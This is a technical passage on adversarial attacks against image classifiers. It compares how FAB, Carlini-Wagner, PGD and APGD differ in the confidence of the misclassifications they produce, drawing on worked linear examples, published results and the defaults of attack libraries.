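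torchattacks has another trap for anyone who records confidences. It discards examples outside a budget and returns the clean image in their place, and the default budget is 8/255 in every norm. This is a normal limit in l-infinity, but in l2 it is only 0.031, about a seventh of the distance that FAB needed on average on Croce and Hein's standard CIFAR-10 model. A user who switches to l2 and keeps the default will get mostly clean images back, with the model's high clean confidence in the right class.

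### Multiplying the logits leaves the image unchanged

Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, does not change the image FAB returns. The multiplying constant cancels in the distance formula because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it also cancels in the final search.

Rescaling a model's logits leaves the confidence of the returned image unchanged only if the image lies exactly on the boundary. If model A's logits are multiplied by 100, FAB without the final search still stops at 0.2010, but the lead there becomes 4.2 logits and the confidence 0.985. The same code would therefore look like a high-confidence attack on the rescaled model, even though it returns images that model A barely misclassifies and the two models have the same decision boundary.

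Large logits cause a more serious problem for attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, as defensive distillation did for older attacks. With two classes, the size of this gradient is the slope times the probability of the wrong class. It is 0.013 on the clean input of model A, but with the larger logits it rounds to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic. FAB avoids this problem because it uses the gradients of the logits, which have grown by a factor of 100.

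Croce and Hein tested PGD and FAB on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained in 2020 with a new loss function as a defence. PGD, which takes gradient steps inside a fixed budget, here 8/255 in l-infinity, used the cross-entropy and left the network's robust accuracy at 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, and larger steps reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network without adjustment. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%, using PGD on their own loss.

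Croce and Hein explain FAB's success against vanishing gradients by saying that only the gradient's direction matters. This is too strong, because the direction gives the orientation of the plane that approximates the boundary, but the gradient's length determines how far away that plane is. If a network is unusually flat around the clean image, with a lead of 8 logits and a local slope of 4, dividing the lead by the slope puts the boundary at a distance of 2, even if the true distance is 0.2. FAB then moves much too far and has to move back.

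In tests by Pintor and colleagues, FAB did badly on one MNIST network trained with interval bounds, a method aimed at provable robustness. FAB's median l2 perturbation was 2.97, compared with 0.79 for DDN, another minimum-norm attack, even with both attacks tuned separately for each image. With one setting for all images, FAB's median rose to 16.3 and DDN's to 1.15. Pintor and colleagues suspect that this network has noisy gradients and flat regions around clean images. FAB's invariance protects it from inflated logits but not from every kind of misleading gradient.

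### Comparisons with CW, DeepFool and PGD

Croce and Hein compared FAB with CW and with DeepFool, an older attack that also moves to a linear estimate of the boundary. They ran CW with κ = 0 and searched thoroughly, using 40 values of c and 10,000 steps. The table shows the average l2 size of each attack's successful perturbations.

| Model | DeepFool | CW | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
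| MNIST, trained against l-infinity attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against l2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

*AttackBench* limited attacks to 2,000 passes, so it doesn't show how close CW comes to the boundary when it runs in full. On five of these six models, CW's average is within 5% of FAB's. The gap is larger on the MNIST model trained against l-infinity attacks, and the average understates it because it leaves out the images on which CW failed. With an l2 budget of 3, this model classified 46.8% of the images correctly under CW and none under FAB with ten or more starts.

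PGD does not minimise the perturbation, so Croce and Hein compared it with the others on robust accuracy, where a lower value means a stronger attack. They chose five budgets for each model and norm and averaged the accuracy over budgets and models. PGD and FAB had 100 starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 starts on Restricted ImageNet.

| Average robust accuracy (%) | DeepFool | CW | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
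| MNIST and CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 58.8 | not run | 46.1 | 45.5 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, l2 | 56.1 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| The same without one MNIST model, l2 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 39.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet, l-infinity | 35.6 | not run | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet, l2 | 45.7 | not run | 31.8 | 33.2 |

FAB's lead of more than nine points in l2 comes largely from a single network, again the MNIST model trained against l-infinity attacks. With an l2 budget of 2, the model's robust accuracy was 64.4% under CW, 57.8% under PGD and 0.2% under FAB. FAB needed restarts to get this low, as a single start left robust accuracy at 15.6%. Without this model, FAB's lead over CW falls to 1.3 points. On the same model, PGD was stronger than FAB at the largest l-infinity budget, 0.35, where robust accuracy was 13.8% under PGD and 23.8% under FAB.

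On Restricted ImageNet, PGD had the best result in 13 of 15 cases in l-infinity and 14 of 15 in l2, though usually by a small margin. FAB did better than PGD in l1 on both groups of datasets, averaging 29.5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared with 49.5% for PGD.

FAB saves time by needing only one run for all budgets, because an image counts as robust at every budget smaller than the perturbation FAB found. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with 10 starts and 12,093 with 100, while CW took 3,691. PGD took 31,900 seconds with 100 starts, but that covers five separate budgets. A single budget would take about 6,400 seconds, roughly half of FAB's time with 100 starts.

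### The cost of many classes

FAB needs the gradient of every logit in every round to find the nearest plane. The code in torchattacks computes these gradients one class at a time, so a thousand-class network requires a thousand backward passes per round. Memory use also grows with the number of classes. Even on a robust CIFAR-10 model, which has only ten classes, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per query for the l2 version of FAB and 26 for CW.

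Croce and Hein therefore added a targeted version, which fixes one wrong class and moves only to the plane between that class and the true one. It needs only the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits, however many classes there are. The first target is the class with the second-highest logit on the clean image, and each restart takes the next class down the list. This version counts any wrong label as a success, so its adversarial examples are not targeted in the usual sense.

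The restriction barely weakens the attack and can even strengthen it. With the ten highest-ranked classes as targets, the targeted version almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the original was almost always better on MNIST. The choice of version hardly affects the confidence profile, because both stop at the boundary with the true class.

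### Other attacks that stop at the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the jump to the nearest linear boundary five years before FAB appeared at a conference. DeepFool repeats this jump from each new point and stops as soon as the model mislabels the image (*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2018). Implementations then push the image slightly further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of enlarging the perturbation by 2%. On model A, this results in a distance of 0.204, a lead of 0.16 logits and a confidence of 0.54.

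DeepFool has no step that pulls it back towards the clean image, and it clips pixels to their valid range after each jump instead of accounting for that range when computing the jump. It can therefore reach the boundary far from the point closest to the clean image. At that closest point, the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that DeepFool's steps do not guarantee this and adds a projection that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular.

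In the sideways example on model A, the points at distances of 0.25 and 0.201 both have a confidence of exactly 0.5. A low confidence shows that an attack stopped near the boundary, but not that it found a small perturbation. On the MNIST model trained against l-infinity attacks, DeepFool's average perturbation was more than four times FAB's, and a plot of confidences could easily have hidden the difference.

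Zhang and colleagues' "zero-confidence" attack, MarginAttack, alternates between two kinds of step. A restoration step moves the image towards the decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. A projection step then moves it along the boundary towards the clean image while keeping the margin roughly constant. The last 20 steps are all restoration steps, so that the image ends up on the wrong side of the boundary.

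On a standard CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.16, MarginAttack succeeded on 93.3% of images, CW with ten values of c on 92.1% and DeepFool on 73.3%. In a separate timing test with 200 steps per run, a batch of 200 images took 51 seconds with MarginAttack, 350 with CW and 21 with DeepFool. MarginAttack thus succeeded slightly more often than CW and ran about seven times as fast, though CW had ten times as many steps in the first test as in the timing test.

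Pintor and colleagues' attack, FMN, reaches the boundary by a method closer to PGD. It makes the error as strong as it can within a budget, but adjusts the budget after every step. The budget shrinks by a small percentage when the network misclassifies the image and grows when the network classifies it correctly. The percentage falls to 0.01% by the end. On model A, a change of this size moves the image by 0.00002 and the margin by 0.0008 logits. FMN therefore ends at almost the same confidence as FAB, even though each step is meant to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

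When the attacks were tuned separately for each image, the median l2 perturbation on a robust CIFAR-10 model was 0.61 for FMN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for CW. FAB came within 10% of its final result after 18 queries, FMN after 28 and CW after 67. Pintor and colleagues used Croce's version of FAB from AdverTorch, which has no final search, so a small part of FAB's extra distance may come from overshooting the decision boundary.

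## PGD, an attack that spends its whole budget

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for the strongest error within a fixed budget. CW stops at the lead set by kappa and FAB stops at the decision boundary, but PGD's objective doesn't reward smaller changes. Its search therefore continues past the boundary, and the confidence it reaches depends mainly on how much of the budget is left when it crosses. Confidence also depends on details that papers often omit, such as the step size and which image along the path the code returns.

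### Steps, projections and restarts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to test networks and to train robust ones. For an input x with true class y, one run goes as follows:

1. PGD picks a random starting point within the budget epsilon of x. Some versions start at x instead.
2. It computes the gradient of a loss at the current image, usually the cross-entropy of the true class.
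3. It takes a step of fixed size α that raises the loss. In l-infinity, every pixel value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In l2, the whole image moves a distance α along the gradient.
4. If the perturbation is now larger than epsilon, PGD projects it back onto the budget. In l-infinity, it cuts off each pixel's change at plus or minus epsilon. In l2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length epsilon.
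5. It clips the pixels to between 0 and 1 and returns to step 2, until it has taken a set number of steps.

In l-infinity, each step is

new x' = P[ x' + α · sign(∇L(x')) ]

where x' is the current image, L is the loss and P stands for the projection and clipping. The attack climbs the loss despite the word "descent" in its name, which refers to the negative of the loss. Taking the sign, or dividing by the length in l2, removes the gradient's size and keeps only its direction. In exact arithmetic, PGD would move just as fast where the loss is nearly flat as where it is steep.

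A restart repeats the run from another random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST network with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The share of images that the attack turned into errors therefore rose from 5.6% to 9.5%. The additional images were harder to turn into errors and probably have small leads. If so, a more thorough attack would lower the average confidence of its successes.

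The random start matters much less on any single image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images until the loss stopped rising. The final images were far apart, but their losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

### Models A and B at a budget of 0.5

On a linear model with two classes, PGD ends at the edge of the budget in the steepest direction. The adversarial margin there is

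M = s(epsilon - r)

where s is the slope and r the boundary distance. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the standard model A (slope 40, boundary distance 0.2) ends at a lead of 12 logits and a confidence of 0.99999. The robust model B (slope 5, boundary distance 0.4) ends at a lead of only 0.5 logits and a confidence of 0.62. FAB, and CW with κ = 0, end at a confidence of 0.5 on both models.

PGD's confidences also vary much more than those of Carlini-Wagner and FAB, because boundary distances differ from image to image. If these distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, model A's slope would give leads spread evenly between 0 and 20 logits, and only 11% of the successful examples would have a confidence below 0.9. With model B's slope, the leads would run from 0 to 2.5 logits, and 88% of the examples would be below 0.9. PGD therefore normally produces a few low-confidence errors on a standard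 model, from images whose boundary lies just inside the budget.

The formula assumes that the margin keeps rising at the same rate beyond the boundary, but this may not hold in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rises steadily, then levels off after a few steps.

### First, last or best image

PGD passes through many images before it reaches the edge of the budget, and some of them may already be misclassified. The rule for choosing among these images can change the confidence more than the choice of model does. The table is for PGD that starts at the clean image and takes steps of 0.01, with a budget of 0.5.

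| Returned image | Model A: lead | Model A: confidence | Model B: lead | Model B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First misclassified image | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Last image after 40 steps | 8 | 0.9997 | 0 | no error yet |
| Last image after 50 or more steps | 12 | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Image with the highest loss, 50 or more steps | 12 | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

If PGD stops at the first success, the last step carries the image across the boundary, so the lead cannot exceed the slope times the step size, which is 0.4 logits on model A. Stopping early therefore makes PGD a low-confidence attack, whatever the budget. Larger steps weaken this effect. With steps of 0.125, the first misclassified image on model A has a lead of 2 logits and a confidence of 0.88.

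According to *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for version 2.3 of the Foolbox library, each PGD run stops by default as soon as it finds an adversarial example. A binary search, with 20 steps by default, also adjusts the budget and the step size together, so the user's epsilon is only an initial value. If this search settles on the smallest budget that works, the confidence on both models is close to 0.5. Someone who ran this attack with default settings and called it PGD would have reported the confidence profile of a minimum-norm attack. Foolbox 3 is a complete rewrite, so these defaults may not apply to later experiments.

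CleverHans, another attack library, runs all the steps and returns the last image without checking its label. Its default settings are ten steps of 0.05 and a budget of 0.3. If the user supplies no labels, the code takes the model's prediction as the true class. On an image the model gets wrong, PGD then pushes away from the wrong class and may correct the error.

Returning the last image can also discard a successful adversarial example. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and torchattacks returned the last image even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. They call this a "silent success" and recommend wrapping the attack in a function that records the best image so far.

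Papers define the "best" adversarial example differently. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues keep the one with the best loss, which usually favours confident errors. *AttackBench* ranks attacks by distance, so Cinà and colleagues keep the closest adversarial example, even when the attack's own code would return a different one. For the run in the table, the first rule gives model A a lead of 12 logits and the second gives it a lead of 0.4.

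Stopping PGD early does not lower the confidence of an adversarial example if the attack has begun to cycle and the user keeps the highest-loss image. With a fixed step size and no randomness, PGD repeats the same sequence of images forever once it returns to one it has already visited. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PGD that stops when it detects such a cycle and gives the same estimate of robustness with less computation. The savings can be large, since the current recommendation, according to the paper, is thousands of steps per image.

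### Step size, number of steps and APGD

PGD needs enough steps to reach the edge of its budget. The 40 steps of 0.01 in the table cover only 0.4, which is less than the budget and takes the image exactly to model B's boundary. A random start means PGD needs more steps, because in an image with thousands of pixel values, a random perturbation lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect the margin. PGD has to replace that part of the perturbation with movement in the steepest direction.

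Suppose PGD starts with a sideways perturbation of size 0.5 and takes steps of 0.125, a quarter of the budget. Croce and Hein tried six step sizes and chose this fraction for their l2 comparison of PGD with FAB.

| Steps | Model A: lead | Model B: lead | Model B: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | -0.15 | no error yet |
| 5 | 8.6 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 12 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

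Model A's confidence is above 0.99 in every row. On model B, cutting the attack from five steps to four makes it fail. Short runs are therefore a particular problem on robust models, where reaching the boundary uses most of the budget. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20.

If the step is too large, the image can jump back and forth across the best region without settling. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore replaced the fixed step size with an automatic one. This version, called Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. From the sideways start above, the first step already gives a lead of 9.9 logits on model A and 0.24 on model B. Each later move also includes a quarter of the previous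 one, as momentum.

APGD checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

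Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, on which the largest step size worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that these large steps act as a kind of informed random search.

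APGD tracks the image with the highest loss but does not necessarily return it. When a user calls the Torchattacks version of APGD in the usual way, it returns the latest misclassified image. That image often has a high loss, but the model may have misclassified an earlier one more confidently. Further restarts run only on the images for which every earlier run failed, so they add successes without raising the model's confidence on existing ones. If every run fails, the attack returns the clean image.

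An option in the same code returns the highest-loss image from all the restarts, without checking whether the model misclassifies it. With cross-entropy and more than two classes, the model may classify this image correctly, since a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Anyone who uses this option needs to check the labels before recording confidences. The library runs ten steps by default, while Croce and Hein used 100 in AutoAttack.

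### Which losses reward confidence

Models A and B have two classes, so cross-entropy and the logit margin rise and fall together, and PGD takes the same steps with either loss. With more classes, the two losses can be highest on different images once the attack has changed the label.

| Loss | What improves it after the label has changed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | a lower probability for the true class |
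| Cross-entropy, targeted | a higher probability for the target class |
| Logit margin | a larger lead of the best wrong class over the true class |
| Logit margin with a cap at kappa | nothing, once the lead reaches kappa |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | a larger lead over the true class, relative to the spread of the top logits |

Untargeted cross-entropy keeps pushing the true class's probability down, regardless of which wrong class gains. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.01 could mean a confidence of 0.99 in a single wrong class, or 0.11 in each of nine. The plain logit margin has a similar limitation, since it ignores every wrong class except the leading one. Targeted cross-entropy is the only loss in the table that directly maximises the probability of one wrong class. An attacker who wants the most confident error can run it once for each target and keep the best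 result.

Capping the loss at κ gives PGD a stopping point like CW's. With κ = 0, the loss is flat as soon as the image is misclassified, so PGD stops within one step of the boundary. With κ = 5 and steps of 0.01, it stops on model A at a lead between 5 and 5.4 logits, but on model B it runs out of budget at a lead of 0.5. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their robust MNIST network with Carlini and Wagner's loss, in its ordinary form and with κ = 50. The network's accuracy was 94.0% and 93.9%, respectively. Such a small difference is expected if κ mainly changes how far successful examples go past the boundary, which accuracy does not measure.

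Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged. For a true class y, it is

DLR = -(z_y - max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) - z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the adversarial margin. DLR is therefore positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. It needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to models A and B.

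Dividing by the spread of the logits removes most of the reward for confidence, as two errors on a four-class model show. In the first, the winning class leads the true class by 3 logits and the other two classes by 6, which gives a confidence of 0.95 and a DLR of 0.5. In the second, the winning class leads the other two wrong classes by 0.1 and 0.2 logits and the true class by 1.5. The confidence is only 0.34, but the DLR is 7.5, so maximising DLR favours the second error. If the true class has the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator are equal, so DLR is 1 however large the gaps are, and its gradient is zero.

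Croce and Hein also define a targeted version, which changes the numerator to the target's lead over the true class and the denominator to z_(1) minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. AutoAttack runs it against nine target classes and counts any wrong label as a success. Targeting several classes in turn finds errors that repeated untargeted runs miss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was lower under the targeted version than under the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, and in one of them it was 35.9% instead of 48.4%.

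How often the attack found an error depended more on the choice of loss than on the automatic step size. The table shows average robust accuracy on the 43 models, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The PGD row is for the version that was most often the best of the six.

| Average robust accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step epsilon/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
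| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the average by more than four points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by one or two.

The order reverses for classifiers with a random component, whose prediction for the same image can change from one run to the next. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases, and APGD left a lower robust accuracy with cross-entropy than with DLR in all of them (11.7% against 15.9% on one classifier). They attribute this to cross-entropy continuing to lower the true class's probability, which makes the error more likely to survive the random changes. This supports the distinction between the two losses, though Croce and Hein report accuracies, not the confidence of each example.

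### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy is weakest at the start of an attack, when the model is very sure of the true class. Its gradient is

-(1 - p_y) ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i

where p_i is the probability of class i. On model A, the length of this gradient is 0.013 at the clean image, 20 at the boundary and almost 40 at the edge of the budget. PGD discards the length, so the small initial value does no harm as long as the computer can represent it.

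Rounding can break this. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when it is within about 3 × 10^-8 of 1, which corresponds to a lead of more than about 17 logits. The first term of the gradient, which lowers the true class's logit, then disappears. The remaining terms are tiny and may point in a worse direction, and at a lead of around 100 logits they round to zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point and returns the clean image with some random noise.

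Ullah and Khojasteh measured leads of more than 17 logits on clean CIFAR-10 images. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found the problem in several networks that nobody had designed as defences. Many of the images on which attacks failed had a cross-entropy below 10^-8, which corresponds to a lead of more than 18 logits.

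Lee and Chandrakasan tried two repairs. One divides the logits by a constant before computing the loss. The other uses the second most likely class as the label and moves the image towards that class, so that the loss starts out large. The second repair generally worked better. They applied it to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed, and gave the ordinary attack extra random starts to make the comparison fair. The table shows the accuracy that remained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. FGSM in the table is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

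| Network | PGD | PGD, repaired | FGSM | FGSM, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 6.26% | 0.10% | 28.66% | 9.93% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.02% | 0% | 21.90% | 11.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-11 | 7.94% | 4.10% | 11.32% | 7.44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 2.02% | 0.40% | 19.78% | 3.36% |

PGD lost far less than FGSM in most of these cases, but it missed a nonrandom set of images, including some on which the model was most certain of the right answer. A confidence profile based on unrepaired PGD therefore omits them. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, reduced the problem. On another small CIFAR-10 network, the repair lowered the accuracy under PGD by 0.87 points without weight decay and by 0.19 points with it.

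The failure can be far worse on networks with inflated logits. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy but 41.2% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, with no other change to the attack, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, as it had on Pang and colleagues' network.

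A scale-free loss cannot help when the gradients are misleading for other reasons. On a CIFAR-10 network with discontinuous outputs, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR. Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%, and a longer run on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%.

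## What decides how confident a successful attack is

On a linear model, FAB, CW and PGD can move an image in the same direction but return examples with very different confidences, because they stop at different distances. A perturbation of size d in the steepest direction gives the wrong class a lead of s(d - r), where s is the slope and r is the image's distance from the decision boundary. The model and the image determine s and r, and the attack determines d. The table applies this formula to the two hypothetical models, with an l2 budget of 0.5 for PGD and no limit for FAB or CW.

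| Attack | Stops at distance | Final lead | Model A (standard) | Model B (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, or CW with κ = 0 | r | 0 | distance 0.2, lead 0, confidence 0.50 | distance 0.4, lead 0, confidence 0.50 |
| CW with κ = 5 | r + κ/s | κ | distance 0.325, lead 5, confidence 0.993 | distance 1.4, lead 5, confidence 0.993 |
| PGD | epsilon | s(epsilon - r) | distance 0.5, lead 12, confidence 0.99999 | distance 0.5, lead 0.5, confidence 0.62 |

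Which attack produces the most confident error depends on the model and the settings. PGD does on model A, but CW with κ = 5 does on model B, where it needs a much larger perturbation than PGD. CW and PGD return the same image if epsilon equals r + κ/s, which for κ = 5 is 0.325 on model A and 1.4 on model B.

"High-confidence" is therefore a better label for an attack's settings than for the attack itself. *ML-LOO* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, uses the term this way. Its low- and high-confidence CW attacks have confidence parameters (kappa) of 0 and 50, and its low- and high-confidence PGD attacks have l-infinity budgets of 0.005 and 0.03. Kappa sets the same logit lead on every model, but the lead that a given budget produces varies by model. To reach a confidence of 0.99, which takes a lead of 4.6 logits, PGD needs an l2 budget of 0.315 on model A and 1.32 on model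 B.

PGD's final lead can also be written without the slope. If L is the true class's lead on the clean image, then s = L/r, and the final lead is

M = L(epsilon/r - 1)

This gives 8 × 1.5 = 12 logits for model A and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for model B. The result depends on how many times the budget exceeds the boundary distance, multiplied by the model's initial confidence. With more than two classes, L must be the lead over the class the model predicts after the attack, which may not be the runner-up on the clean image.

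### How straight is the path?

All of this assumes that the margin rises at a constant rate both before and after the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's evidence covers only the part of the path before the boundary. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the target class's logit had a correlation above 0.9 with the position on the path.

That test is lenient, because a logit that rose with the cube of the distance would still have a correlation of 0.92 with a straight line, although its slope at the end of the path would be three times the average. Carlini and Wagner also checked only the target's logit, but the margin depends on the true class's logit too. If model B's margin rose three times as fast beyond the boundary as before it, PGD would end with a lead of 1.5 logits and a confidence of 0.82, compared with 0.62 in the table.

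In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked 6,466 small image classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, at budgets from 0.1/255 up to the full pixel range. On CIFAR-10, the networks' average confidence in their wrong predictions rose with the budget at first and then fell. This attack takes a single step, so a larger budget moves the image farther along a fixed line. Confidence would have kept rising if the slope along that line were constant, so the fall is some evidence that the slope changes farther from the original image.

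The fall does not apply to PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step. Any image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the highest lead PGD could reach on a given image cannot shrink as the budget grows. But if the margin levels off, the linear formula will overestimate the lead at large budgets.

Recent work supports treating the decision boundary as flat more for robust models than for standard ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same CIFAR-10 networks. They located the nearest boundary point for each image, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. Near the images, the standard network's boundary curved more, on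 average bending away from the image. The curvature was also larger in the directions found by the attack than in random directions, so the flat approximation is least accurate in the directions attacks use.

However, the margin's slope can vary even when the boundary is flat. If a model's margin were the cube of a linear function, the boundary would be flat but the slope would change with distance from it. Paiton and colleagues measured where the margin is zero and how that surface bends, but not how fast the margin grows beyond it.

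A more direct test is to measure L on the clean image, estimate r with FAB, and compare the formula's prediction, L(epsilon/r - 1), with the lead that PGD reaches. A shortfall that grows with the budget probably means the margin is levelling off, while a shortfall at every budget may mean PGD has not converged. Repeating the run with more steps would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Why an error can end at low confidence

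Several things can produce a barely misclassified image, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| The objective rewards small changes | FAB, and CW with κ = 0, end at 0.50 on both models | a larger κ in CW; FAB has no such setting |
| The attack stops at the first error | PGD with steps of 0.01 ends at 0.60 on model A | running all the steps |
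| Any error counts as a success | PGD's lead of 0.5 logits on model B counts in full | requiring a minimum lead |
| The margin rises slowly | model B gains only 0.5 logits between 0.4 and 0.5 | a larger budget |
| The boundary is close to the budget | an image with r = 0.48 on model A ends at 0.69 | a larger budget |

Unlike the other causes, the success rule affects only which images enter the confidence profile. Requiring a lead of 5 logits would raise the average confidence of the recorded successes without making any example stronger.

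Continuing an attack from the image it returned can show whether the low confidence comes from stopping early or from a limit set by the model. Starting from PGD's first misclassified image, the remaining steps raise the confidence from 0.60 to 0.99999 on model A, but only from 0.51 to 0.62 on model B. The stopping rule caused the low confidence on model A, while the low confidence on model B comes mostly from the slope and the small budget left after crossing the decision boundary.

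### Which images enter the profile

If model B's boundary distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, PGD with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on the half of the images nearest the boundary, with leads from 0 to 2.5 logits and a median confidence of 0.78. If model A's distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, PGD with the same budget succeeds on every image, with leads from 4 to 20 logits and confidence always above 0.98.

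The difference comes from how many successes have their boundary in a band just inside the edge of the budget. A success has a lead below m only if its boundary lies within m/s of that edge. With two classes, a confidence below 0.9 means a lead below 2.2 logits, so the band is 0.055 wide on model A and 0.44 wide on model B. In the example, model A has no images with a boundary in its band, which runs from 0.445 to 0.5. Model B's band runs from 0.06 to 0.5 and contains 88% of its successes.

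Successful attacks thus tend towards low confidence only under certain conditions. FAB and CW with κ = 0 produce low-confidence examples by design, while PGD tends to do so only if many of the images within reach have their boundaries in this band.

Selection can also make the average lead over successful attacks fall even when the lead on every image rises. Suppose a model has a slope of 5, and half of the images have a boundary distance of 0.1 and the other half 0.45. With a budget of 0.4, PGD succeeds only on the nearer half, with a lead of 1.5 logits. Raising the budget to 0.5 increases those leads to 2 logits, but PGD now also succeeds on the other half with a lead of only 0.25, so the average over all successes falls to 1.125.

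Paiton and colleagues' measurements show how different the distances are on real networks. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that both networks classified correctly. The adversarially trained network had been trained with perturbations of size 0.5. Dividing their published accuracies by the clean accuracy gives the share of images with an error no farther away than a given l2 distance:

| l2 distance | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
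|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 97% |

On the standard network, an attack with a budget of 0.5 crosses the boundary with at least half its budget left on 98 of the 100 images. If the slope were the same as model A's, those 98 would end with leads of at least 10 logits. On the adversarially trained network, the boundary is within the budget for only 28 images, and 23 of those have distances between 0.1 and 0.5. With model B's slope, all 23 would end below a confidence of 0.9. The distances are measured, but the slopes come from the hypothetical models, so these leads and confidences are predictions.

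Fewer directions also lead to an error on the adversarially trained network. Within a distance of 0.5, the closest direction led to an error for 28% of the images and the next perpendicular direction for only 7%. On the standard network, even the tenth direction led to an error for every image. A PGD run that heads slightly the wrong way will usually still succeed on the standard network, but on the adversarially trained one it may fail and be left out of the profile.

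Long training may cause more attacks to fail. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, noticed that networks trained well past their best test loss often had vanishing loss gradients at points far from the boundary, which made the fast gradient sign method much less effective there. Attacks of this kind would fail on some of the most distant images for numerical reasons, in addition to those beyond the budget.

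### Measurements on standard and robust models

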